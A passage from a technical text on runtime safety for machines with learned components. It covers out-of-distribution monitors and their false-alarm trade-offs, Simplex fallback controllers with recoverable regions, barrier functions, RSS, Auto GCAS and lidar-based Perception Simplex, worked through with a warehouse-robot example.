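These trials show that both monitors can work on a real car but give no detection or false-alarm rates. Aslam and colleagues also had not yet validated the second reaction, switching to the program without AI. The retrained network recognised a person in much the same scene it had just learned from, which is little evidence that it would recognise people lying in other places.

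### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data. A monitor for such inputs usually has to learn from familiar examples alone, because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no single method can learn to do this in all circumstances. One difficulty is that the same image could come from either source. The best answer then depends on how often each source produces it, which a monitor cannot learn from familiar examples alone.

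*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that OOD detection can remain unlearnable even if no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar, but that it becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor then accepts an input only if it is within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

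There is no such gap in the warehouse, because a crouching worker in a dark jacket can look very much like the pallet beside them, and the training data contain many pallets.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular methods test whether the network's internal values, or activations, are unusual, or whether it is unsure which known class to choose, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two produced similar activations. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

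Monitors also miss unfamiliar objects in benchmark tests. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, tested monitors on objects from classes that the detector had never learned. When set to accept 95% of familiar objects, their own method accepted 14% to 24% of the unfamiliar ones if the detector was trained on street scenes, and 29% to 44% if it was trained on general photographs. The method rejected a giraffe that the detector had labelled a horse with 96% confidence, but it accepted a zebra as a horse.

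Monitors perform worse the more closely unfamiliar images resemble the familiar classes. At the same 95% setting, a method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 61% of unfamiliar images that resembled those classes, but only 18% of images of textures.

Lee and colleagues scored the monitor only on objects that the detector had found, so a person it missed entirely would not count against the monitor. The *FindMeIfYouCan* benchmark (2025) also counts missed objects.

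Engineers can guarantee a limit on the share of familiar objects that a monitor rejects, but not on the share of unfamiliar objects it accepts, because that depends on objects nobody has sampled. Lee and colleagues obtain this limit by ranking each new object among familiar ones, much as conformal prediction ranks errors. The limit holds if the reference data match the data encountered in use.

### Missed failures and needless stops

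A more sensitive monitor catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for the runway detector, covering operating conditions, unfamiliar images and activations. Together, the monitors caught 48% of the images on which the detector was wrong, but they also rejected correct results on 31% of all images.

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images. A monitor that rejected 41% at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the combination was only slightly better than chance. The activation monitor was more selective, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The comparison slightly understates the usefulness of the monitor of operating conditions, which has to reject images from outside the intended conditions even when the detector gets them right.

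Yatbaz and colleagues measured false alarms at many levels of sensitivity. When TRIM caught 80% of the frames with a missed object, it also raised an alarm in 50% of the frames without one. Suppose a monitor in the warehouse has the same rates per encounter with a person, and every alarm stops the robot. The robot meets 60 people an hour, and in one encounter out of 10,000 the camera network misses someone for dangerously long. Without a monitor, the robot would have 0.006 dangerous failures per hour.

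| Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Needless stops per hour | Uncaught dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 14 | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 80% | 50% | 30 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 90% | 64% | 39 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95% | 76% | 46 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99% | 92% or more | 55 or more | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the last row, the robot stops for nearly everyone it meets, yet the monitor still misses dangerous failures at 60 times the highest rate that SIL 2 allows. To meet that limit, the monitor would have to catch about 99.98% of failures. Even if it caught only 90%, just one alarm in about 7,000 would be genuine, and the staff would soon want to switch it off.

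These figures come from one research monitor tested on difficult traffic scenes, and a warehouse should be easier. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM as a low-overhead addition to other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

### When the monitor has the same blind spots

A learned monitor can fail on the same images as the network it supervises. If both are trained on data that contain few crouching workers, for example, both may learn little about them. Labeling errors can cause the same problem. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM to predict a detector's misses, which they identified by comparing the detector's output with human annotations. If the annotators overlook a worker whom the detector also misses, the comparison shows no error, and the monitor learns not to raise an alarm.

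A monitor that reads the network's activations also depends on which features of the input those activations preserve. Lee and colleagues applied the same distance measure to different layers of a detector trained on general photographs. The AUROC was 93% at the last general-purpose layer but 65% at a later layer built for the known classes. Training did not require the later layer to preserve the features that distinguish an unfamiliar object.

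Shared weaknesses of this kind are common-cause failures. A monitor should be judged by how often it misses the network's errors, because it can miss a large share of them and still have a low overall error rate. Engineers can reduce the overlap by building the monitor with different training data, a different sensor or a hand-written rule. In the car-park trial, the poster misled the camera network but not the lidar network, because lidar measures shape and a flat poster is not shaped like a truck.

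### Detecting only the errors that matter

Many errors are harmless, so a monitor need only catch the hazardous ones. If the camera network misses a worker 20 m behind the robot, or mistakes one kind of pallet for another, nobody is in danger. The Connected Dependability Cage therefore ignores disagreements outside the safe zone. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores monitors on whether they prevent hazardous errors while ignoring benign ones. Its own fuzzy-logic monitor reduced hazards about as well as its competitors and caused less disruption. In one comparison, however, two standard learned monitors were no better than random alarms.

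The reply is right about what a monitor has to achieve, and following it can prevent many needless stops. But the monitor still has to distinguish hazardous errors from harmless ones. This is fairly easy when an object appears in the output, because its position and speed show whether the robot could hit it, but much harder when a person is missing, because the danger depends on where that person is, which the output doesn't show.

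A monitor can check the robot's planned movement instead of the network's accuracy. Or's warehouse robot, for example, needed 0.95 m to stop but could confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor. A monitor that compared these two distances would reject the movement without determining whether the camera network had missed anyone. It would need a trustworthy measurement of the clear floor, and it would stop the robot at many blind corners where nobody was standing.

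## Fallback controllers and the conditions for switching to them

A monitor's alarm helps only if the robot can still do something safe when the alarm comes. Engineers therefore need a simpler fallback controller that can bring the robot to a safe state, and a rule that switches to it early enough. With the right rule, they can bound the robot's failures without having to detect that the learned planner has failed.

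### Three architectures

ISO/IEC describes three ways of building a safe system around a learned component, which designers can combine or use singly.

In one arrangement, a detection mechanism switches from the learned component to a back-up that does not use AI, which may be another controller or simply a power cut. ISO/IEC adds that a moving machine must switch while it can still reach a safe state.

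The second architecture has a supervisor that restricts the learned component's commands to a safe range, as a speed cap does.

The third is redundancy, in which several networks do the same task and the system combines their answers, for example by a vote. Errors that the networks share remove much of the benefit, as with redundant hardware, so ISO/IEC recommends using different training data, sensors, labelling rules and development teams for each network. Redundancy only makes failures rarer, because it does not limit what the robot does when the majority is wrong, which a back-up or a supervisor can do.

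### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. It is still in use, for example as the run-time layer in Zheng and colleagues' proposal for machines that rely on large language and vision models.

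Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller, which is the learned planner in the warehouse robot, performs well, but nobody has verified it. The fallback controller is simple enough to verify, and in this robot it only applies the brakes. In every control period, a decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the motors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

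The decision module needs to know the recoverable region, the set of physical states from which the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it formally. Let U be the set of unsafe states, f(s, a) the state that follows when the machine carries out command a in state s, and β(s) the fallback controller's command. The recoverable region R is the largest set for which

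s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅.

Once the machine's state is in R, the fallback controller keeps it there, and R contains no unsafe state. The decision module permits the advanced controller's command a only if the next state, f(s, a), is also in R. If the machine's motion is uncertain, every possible next state must be in R.

The guarantee follows by induction:

1. The machine starts in R.
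2. Suppose it is in R at some step. If the module permits the command, the next state is in R, because the module has just checked this. If the module refuses it, the fallback controller acts, and the next state is in R by definition.
3. The machine is therefore in R at every step, and never in an unsafe state.

The proof does not depend on any property of the advanced controller, so it holds whether the controller is a neural network or a random-number generator. Developers could retrain the planner every night without affecting the proof, but they would have to restart a failure-free test record each time.

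### The warehouse robot's stopping distance

Suppose the decision module checks the robot every 0.1 seconds. The robot is travelling at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², harder than in the earlier example, but no program caps its speed. The planner can accelerate it by at most 1 m/s². If the module allows one more period of planner control and then has to switch, the robot travels at constant speed for another 0.3 seconds before the brakes act.

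| Phase | Duration | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner accelerates as hard as it can | 0.1 s | 2.0 to 2.1 m/s | 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.3 s | 2.1 m/s | 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 m |
| Braking | 1.05 s | 2.1 m/s to 0 | 2.1² / (2 × 2) ≈ 1.10 m |
| Total | 1.45 s | | 1.94 m |

The module may therefore leave the planner in control for another period only if the nearest fixed obstacle is at least 1.94 m ahead. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 1.45 = 2.32 m before the robot stops, so the required distance rises to 4.26 m. The person may still walk into the robot, but only after it has stopped.

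For any speed v, the required distance to a fixed obstacle is

0.1v + 0.005 + 0.3(v + 0.1) + (v + 0.1)² / 4.

Consider the worst possible planner, one that accelerates as hard as it can towards a pallet 3 m away.

| Time | Distance to pallet | Speed | Distance required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.00 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.94 m | Permit |
| 0.1 s | 2.80 m | 2.1 m/s | 2.09 m | Permit |
| 0.2 s | 2.58 m | 2.2 m/s | 2.24 m | Permit |
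| 0.3 s | 2.36 m | 2.3 m/s | 2.40 m | Brake |

The robot then needs 0.3 × 2.3 + 2.3² / 4 ≈ 2.01 m and stops about a third of a metre short of the pallet. A planner that alternates between speeding up and slowing down, repeats an old command or crashes cannot do worse, because the module has already assumed the hardest possible acceleration in each period. (For the induction to be exact, the state also has to include how much of the 0.3-second delay has passed.)

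Phan and colleagues also describe a less cautious check, which simulates the command the controller has actually given. If the planner commands a steady 2 m/s, the robot needs only 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.80 m. This saves 14 cm, but the proof then also depends on the motors carrying out the command accurately.

### Checking the fallback plan at run time

For a robot that brakes in a straight line, engineers can work out the recoverable region by hand. For aircraft that have to turn away from one another, they may be unable to prove much about any fallback controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the prior proof with a check at run time. Each control period has four steps:

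1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a sequence that begins with this command and ends with one that the machine can safely repeat forever, such as standing still.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it from the list.

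If the new sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old sequence, which has already passed. The induction now applies to the stored sequence. That sequence is safe at the start, only another safe sequence can replace it, and the part that remains after each command is still safe. The machine therefore stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, and a late check reduces performance but not safety.

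Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated groups of F-16 fighters that start on a circle and fly straight towards its centre. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks into which other researchers had compressed a very large table of collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had considered only two aircraft at a time. The decision module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart.

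| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. The module checked sequences by simulating a deterministic model, so the guarantee covers only aircraft that fly as the model predicts. The module made a decision every two seconds, and a laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, so a real group of this size would probably need much faster computing.

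When the motion is uncertain, a single simulation isn't enough, so the module has to calculate a set that contains every state the machine could reach. The proofs about the control loop use the same kind of set, but here the module has to calculate it within milliseconds. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds for seven simulated robots subject to small disturbances.

Musau and colleagues used real-time reachability on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their module had 25 milliseconds to calculate everywhere the car might be during the next second, assuming other cars would keep their speed and direction. If any of these positions overlapped with an obstacle or another car's possible positions, a slow obstacle-avoidance program took over.

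Nobody had verified this fallback program, and adding it did not reliably prevent collisions. At 1.5 m/s on a simulated track with obstacles, a camera-based neural network collided in all five runs without Simplex and in four of five with it, although in races with one more car, Simplex reduced the collisions from five to none. Another controller had driven at 0.5 m/s without any collisions, but in one set-up it collided in every run once the team added Simplex. Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions by making the system look further ahead, but the slow fallback program then drove much more of the time.

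### Restricting commands instead of switching

Simplex replaces the planner's command entirely. A supervisor can instead change the command by as little as possible, often with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. The supervisor permits a command u only if

dh(x, u)/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where x is the state and α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. If the planner's command violates the inequality, the supervisor substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

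For the warehouse robot, ignoring delays, let h be the distance d to a pallet minus the braking distance, so h = d − v²/4. The inequality then limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ 2(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the planner may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the pallet is 5 m away. At 3 m it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 2 m it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 m it has to brake at the full 2 m/s². The robot slows down smoothly.

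Full braking always satisfies the inequality in this example, so the supervisor always has a permissible command. With more complicated machines, it may not. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, warn that conflicting constraints can leave the supervisor with no permissible command, and that finding a valid function h for a machine with complicated motion and limited actuators is still an open problem. ISO/IEC suggests using the barrier function to trigger a conventional controller, where one is available, which turns the supervisor back into a form of Simplex.

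Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, applies similar worst-case reasoning to traffic. When one vehicle follows another, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear vehicle then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front vehicle brakes no harder than b_max. If the distance falls below d_min, the rear vehicle must start braking within its response time.

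Suppose the warehouse robot follows a forklift, both at 2 m/s, and the forklift can brake at up to 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.4 seconds, the robot has to keep a distance of

0.8 + 0.08 + 1.44 − 0.5 = 1.82 m.

The last term subtracts the distance the forklift covers while braking. If the forklift hits a rack and stops instantly, that term no longer applies and the robot needs 2.32 m.

RSS allows such exceptions because it also defines who is to blame for a collision. It sets limits on how other road users may reasonably behave, and a vehicle that follows the rules isn't responsible if someone else exceeds those limits. This is useful for deciding how a car should behave in traffic. But a warehouse robot can injure a worker who steps out unexpectedly, whoever is to blame, so its safety function has to allow for how people actually move.

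### Simplex with neural networks on two machines

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the architecture on real hardware, dividing one chip between two isolated systems. The first runs the neural network under Linux, and the design treats everything in it as untrustworthy. The second runs the safety monitor and the fallback controller, and only it can command the motors. If the network's output does not arrive in time, the second system can switch to the fallback controller.

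Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances upright on the end of a rotating arm. A network with 769 parameters balanced the pole, and a standard linear controller was the fallback. The team approximated the recoverable region by an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx < 1, where P is a fixed matrix. The monitor calculated xᵀPx in less than half a microsecond. When someone pushed the pole hard, the monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pole and then returned control to the network.

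The longest network round trip in 10,000 samples took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the control period of 4 milliseconds. The induction also requires checking that the next state will be in the region, but the monitor that Nesti and colleagues used checked only the current state. They explain that computing time was short, that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and that the omission never caused a failure in their experiments. Leaving out the check is reasonable engineering for a pendulum, but it means the result is experimental evidence and not a proof.

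The second machine was a four-wheeled rover driving along a 20-metre corridor. Its neural network received three lidar distances and could command at most 1 m/s, although the rover could reach about 3 m/s. The safety monitor used the same lidar data but not the camera. It defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could continue.

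Nesti and colleagues drove the rover at a wall at nearly full speed, and it stopped in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover finished the course without a collision, although the zones slowed it several times. The paper shows only individual runs, so the experiments demonstrate that the design works but give no failure rate.

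The rover's side zones also have a weakness. The team made them small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, and justified this partly by the network's speed limit of 1 m/s. The fallback therefore relied on a limit in the network it was meant to guard against, and the simulated attack removed that limit.

### What the guarantee assumes

| Assumption | In the warehouse | What can happen if it is false |
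|---|---|---|
| The machine starts in the recoverable region | The robot starts at a standstill with clear floor ahead | The fallback controller may be too late from the outset |
| The module knows the state | It has the robot's speed and the distance to everything the robot could hit | The robot doesn't brake for a person the sensors miss |
| The motion stays within bounds | Braking reaches 2 m/s² and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot hits the pallet at about 1.5 m/s |
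| The actuators work | The brakes act within 0.3 s | The robot doesn't slow down |
| The module is punctual | It completes a check every 0.1 s | One missed check can add 0.35 m to the stopping distance |
| The module is correct and has full control | The program has no dangerous bugs, and the planner has no other route to the motors | A dangerous command reaches the motors |
| The final state remains safe | A stationary robot endangers nobody | The stop itself causes harm |

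Engineers can deal with several of these assumptions using conventional methods. They can fit a second brake and wire the brakes to release only while the decision module sends a regular signal, so that the robot stops if the module crashes. The known-state assumption is harder to justify when the distances come from learned perception.

The software that decides when to switch must meet its deadlines every time, so a good average running time is not enough. On ordinary Linux computers, Musau and colleagues' reachability program missed up to about 3% of its deadlines in some tests. The decision module of Jäger and colleagues (2026) took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within its 50-millisecond period. But that maximum is the longest time measured in 81,749 cycles, not a proven limit, and they recommend a formal timing analysis.

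The assumption about motion can fail badly even if the proof is sound. Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They reversed the advanced controller's steering commands to test how far ahead the decision module had to predict. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was always enough. They then tried a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors, and finally the real robot.

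| Prediction | Largest deviation in the realistic simulator | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The simulator results come from one gentle circle, while the robot also drove tighter ones, which may explain part of the difference. The equations in the proof left out slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, so the "next state" that the module checked was not the state the robot reached. Looking further ahead compensated for this, but Jäger and colleagues found the 0.75 seconds by experiment. Restoring the proof would require adding the missing effects to the equations, which they propose as future work.

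### The F-16's record in service

The US Air Force has used a fallback controller of this kind for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground and pulls it up. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours.

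In Simplex terms, the pilot is the advanced controller. The system doesn't have to detect whether the pilot has lost consciousness in a tight turn or become disoriented. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system uses GPS to compare the aircraft's projected path with a stored terrain map, and starts the recovery at the last instant.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. These figures come from the system's developers, and the rescue counts don't give a failure rate because they leave out crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the record is good evidence that a fallback controller can rescue a machine from an unpredictable controller in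 real use.

The F-16's task is also easier than the warehouse robot's in one respect. Its system can get the position of every hazard it protects against from a stored map, because mountains don't move, but the robot can't locate a crouching worker that way.

### Needless interventions

A fallback controller that intervenes too often can make the advanced controller pointless. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is easy to achieve, since a decision module that rejects every command is perfectly safe. Air Combat Command states that Auto GCAS "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions".

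In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of performance in simulation. On a course with sharp corners, a learned controller averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path, beyond the 1 m limit. With Simplex, the largest deviation fell to 0.708 m and the average speed to 0.492 m/s. The fallback controller alone averaged 0.490 m/s and followed the path slightly more closely, so the learned controller contributed almost nothing on this course.

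Uncertainty makes the problem worse because the module has to allow for more possible movements. In Musau and colleagues' tests, the learned controller drove about 77% of the time when the module treated the car's physical parameters as exact and estimated the car's position from sensors. When the parameters could vary by 45%, that share fell to 1.6%.

The fallback controller can intervene more gently. At 1 m/s, the warehouse robot needs only 2.26 m of clear floor when a person is approaching, compared with 4.26 m at 2 m/s, so it can slow down near people and keep moving. Designers can also train the planner to stay away from the limit. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum and penalised every command that would have taken it out of the recoverable region. In 1,000 test runs, these networks never gave such a command, while networks trained on the fallback controller's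 corrections gave at least one in every run. The penalty reduces interventions, and the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the training has worked.

Engineers can also enlarge the region from which they can prove that a robot can recover. The 2026 delivery robot had two fallback controllers, one that could recover from larger deviations and one that was faster. In simulation, having both let the robot stray an average of 0.44 m from its path under the advanced controller before a switch, compared with 0.39 to 0.41 m with either fallback alone. The gain is modest, and no such method can shorten the distance a robot needs to stop.

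### Rapid switching

Near the edge of the recoverable region, small changes in the measurements can make the module switch back and forth between controllers many times a second. Two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when they alternate, and constant switching also wears out brakes and motors.

The usual remedy is to make it harder to switch back to the advanced controller than to switch away from it. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum switched to the fallback controller when xᵀPx reached 1 and switched back only when it fell below 0.1. Phan and colleagues simulated the network's next several steps and returned control to it only if none of them would trigger another switch. Jäger and colleagues (2025) set a minimum time in fallback mode of 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in their simulations. This minimum contributed to the low average speed.

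Engineers can choose among these return rules for smoothness and speed, because the choice doesn't affect safety as long as the module still checks every command afterwards. The warehouse robot could, for example, wait until it has half a metre more clear floor than the formula requires. Long waits may be unnecessary. The 2026 delivery robot returned control as soon as it was close enough to its path. In three runs on an urban test track with a neural network driving, it needed an average of one intervention per run, and the longest lasted 1.05 seconds.

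## When the safety layer itself depends on perception

The Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module has accurate information about the robot's surroundings. If the camera network supplies the clear distance ahead, the proof depends on a measurement that nobody has verified.

Engineers can allow for small errors in distance by adding a margin. If the reported distance to an obstacle is always within 0.2 m of the true distance, a robot that needs 1.94 m to stop stays safe if the module requires a reported distance of at least 2.14 m. But a missed obstacle has no reported distance, so the module treats the floor as clear out to the camera's full range. A margin large enough to cover that error would keep the robot from ever moving.

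The same difficulty affects safety functions that themselves use learned sensing. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe an emergency brake for cars that senses its surroundings with machine learning and overrides the driver. If its model of the road omits a cyclist, it won't brake for the cyclist. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

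Engineers can add a sensor that does not rely on learning, combine several different networks, or establish a limit on the network's errors and build it into the controller.

### Finding obstacles by geometry

The warehouse robot's safety scanner uses no learned perception, but it covers only a single plane. A lidar with many laser beams also covers the space above and below that plane, but most of its beams hit the floor, so software has to distinguish obstacles from the floor.

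Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, analysed such a program for cars. They first reduced the task to what collision avoidance requires. The car has to determine how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road it must not cross, but it doesn't need to identify the obstacle. Underestimating the distance only makes the car brake early, but overestimating it is dangerous, so overestimates must be strictly limited.

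The 2018 crash in Tempe shows the value of not relying on classification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's timeline, the Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never determined her path because its classification of her kept changing.

The program, called Depth Clustering, processes one vertical column of lidar points at a time:

1. It starts with the lowest point, which it assumes to be on the floor.
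2. For each pair of neighbouring points, it calculates the slope of the line between them. The slope is 0° on a flat floor and 90° on an upright surface.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the program assigns the upper point, and every point above it in the column, to an obstacle.

Suppose a lidar is 1 m above the warehouse floor, its beams are 2° apart, and a board stands on its edge 3 m away.

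| Beam angle below horizontal | Where the beam lands | Slope from the point below |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | Floor, 2.75 m away | 0° |
| 18° | Board, 2.5 cm above the floor | 5.7° |
| 16° | Board, 14 cm above the floor, if the board is that tall | 90° |

A board 10 cm tall gets one point, and the program classifies it as floor because 5.7° is below the threshold. A board at least 14 cm tall gets two points and is always detected. The same is true of any upright surface with two neighbouring points on it, because the slope has to go from 0° to 90° in two steps, and at least one of them must be 45° or more.

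The beams spread out with distance, so the minimum height for guaranteed detection tends to increase. Bansal and colleagues summarise the limit as a straight line, y ≥ ax + b, where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. For the roof lidar on Waymo's test cars, the exact limit was below 0.5 m everywhere within the sensor's 75 m range.

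The guarantee has conditions:

- The beam must return to the sensor. Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold, from 75 m to 0.75 m.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means just under 18 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must reach the ground in front of the obstacle. For Waymo's roof lidar, the nearest such point is 6.7 m away, so other sensors have to cover the area closer to the car.
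- The later steps, which group the points and filter out noise, must not discard a real obstacle. The proof does not cover these steps.

These conditions limit the guarantee, but engineers can list them in advance, unlike the conditions under which the camera network misses a person.

### Perception Simplex

In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues ran this program alongside a learned driving system. They focused on missed obstacles because, in all four fatal crashes for which they had public investigation reports, the automated system had failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it.

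Whenever either detector updates its list, a short program checks every obstacle found from the lidar geometry. If the learned detector has also reported the obstacle, the program does nothing. If it hasn't, and the car could hit the obstacle before stopping, the program applies the brakes.

The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance D at which detection is certain, less a small margin. With braking a and computing delay L, the highest safe speed is

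v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the team's simulation, braking was 7.5 m/s², the delay was 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 m high. The safe speed was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which corresponds to a D of about 21 m. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, but its beams were too far apart to guarantee detection of the obstacle from further than D.

The assumed delay was too short. The team measured up to 38 milliseconds for the geometric program and up to 10 for the checks. Using the 48-millisecond total in the formula lowers the safe speed only slightly, to 17.4 m/s, but that total leaves out the wait for the next lidar scan.

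The team also tested the geometric program on real recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes. Among 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed that the program had detected 7,402 of these, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to the program splitting one vehicle into two boxes, leaving no missed obstacles. If the 7,565 cases were independent, this result would give an upper bound of about four misses in 10,000. The evidence is weaker than that because the same vehicles appear in many consecutive frames and all the scenes were in clear weather.

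In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of them, the team removed the vehicle from the learned detector's output. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately, so Perception Simplex prevented every collision that braking could prevent. At higher speeds, it had more collisions than that car.

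The formal guarantee covers only obstacles that the learned detector misses and that are standing still or moving away. It doesn't cover bad decisions about obstacles the car has detected. If a deer jumps into the road and the detector misses it, the safety layer brakes. Once the detector reports the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes because swerving or braking might cause a worse crash, even if the car then hits the deer. The warehouse scanner is stricter, since it stops the robot whether or not the camera network has detected the worker.

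*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the detection limits to air taxis. It uses a simpler and more cautious rule, under which an obstacle needs two consecutive lidar points to be detected.

### Using learned information in the safety layer

A geometric safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these needless stops by letting the safety layer use lane boundaries from the learned system. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle that the learned system missed if it is in the car's own lane, releases the throttle if it is in a neighbouring lane, and ignores it if it is anywhere else.

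Safety standards usually don't allow a safety layer to depend on learned perception, because an error in the learned system could then disable its own safeguard. The paper allows the safety layer to use a learned function only if that function neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. It prohibits the layer from using a program that prepares data for the learned detector, since one fault in that program could hide an obstacle from both that detector and the safety layer's own.

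In simulation, the unprotected driving system hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, while both versions of the safety layer, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, stopped the car every time. When the obstacle was beside the lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one of ten runs, compared with seven for Synergistic Simplex. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position back to the planner, which found a way around it in 29 of 39 runs. Sending the position back is safe because the safety layer also checks the new plan. All the main tests took place in clear daylight on roads without other traffic, and the faults came from replaying commands recorded on an empty road.

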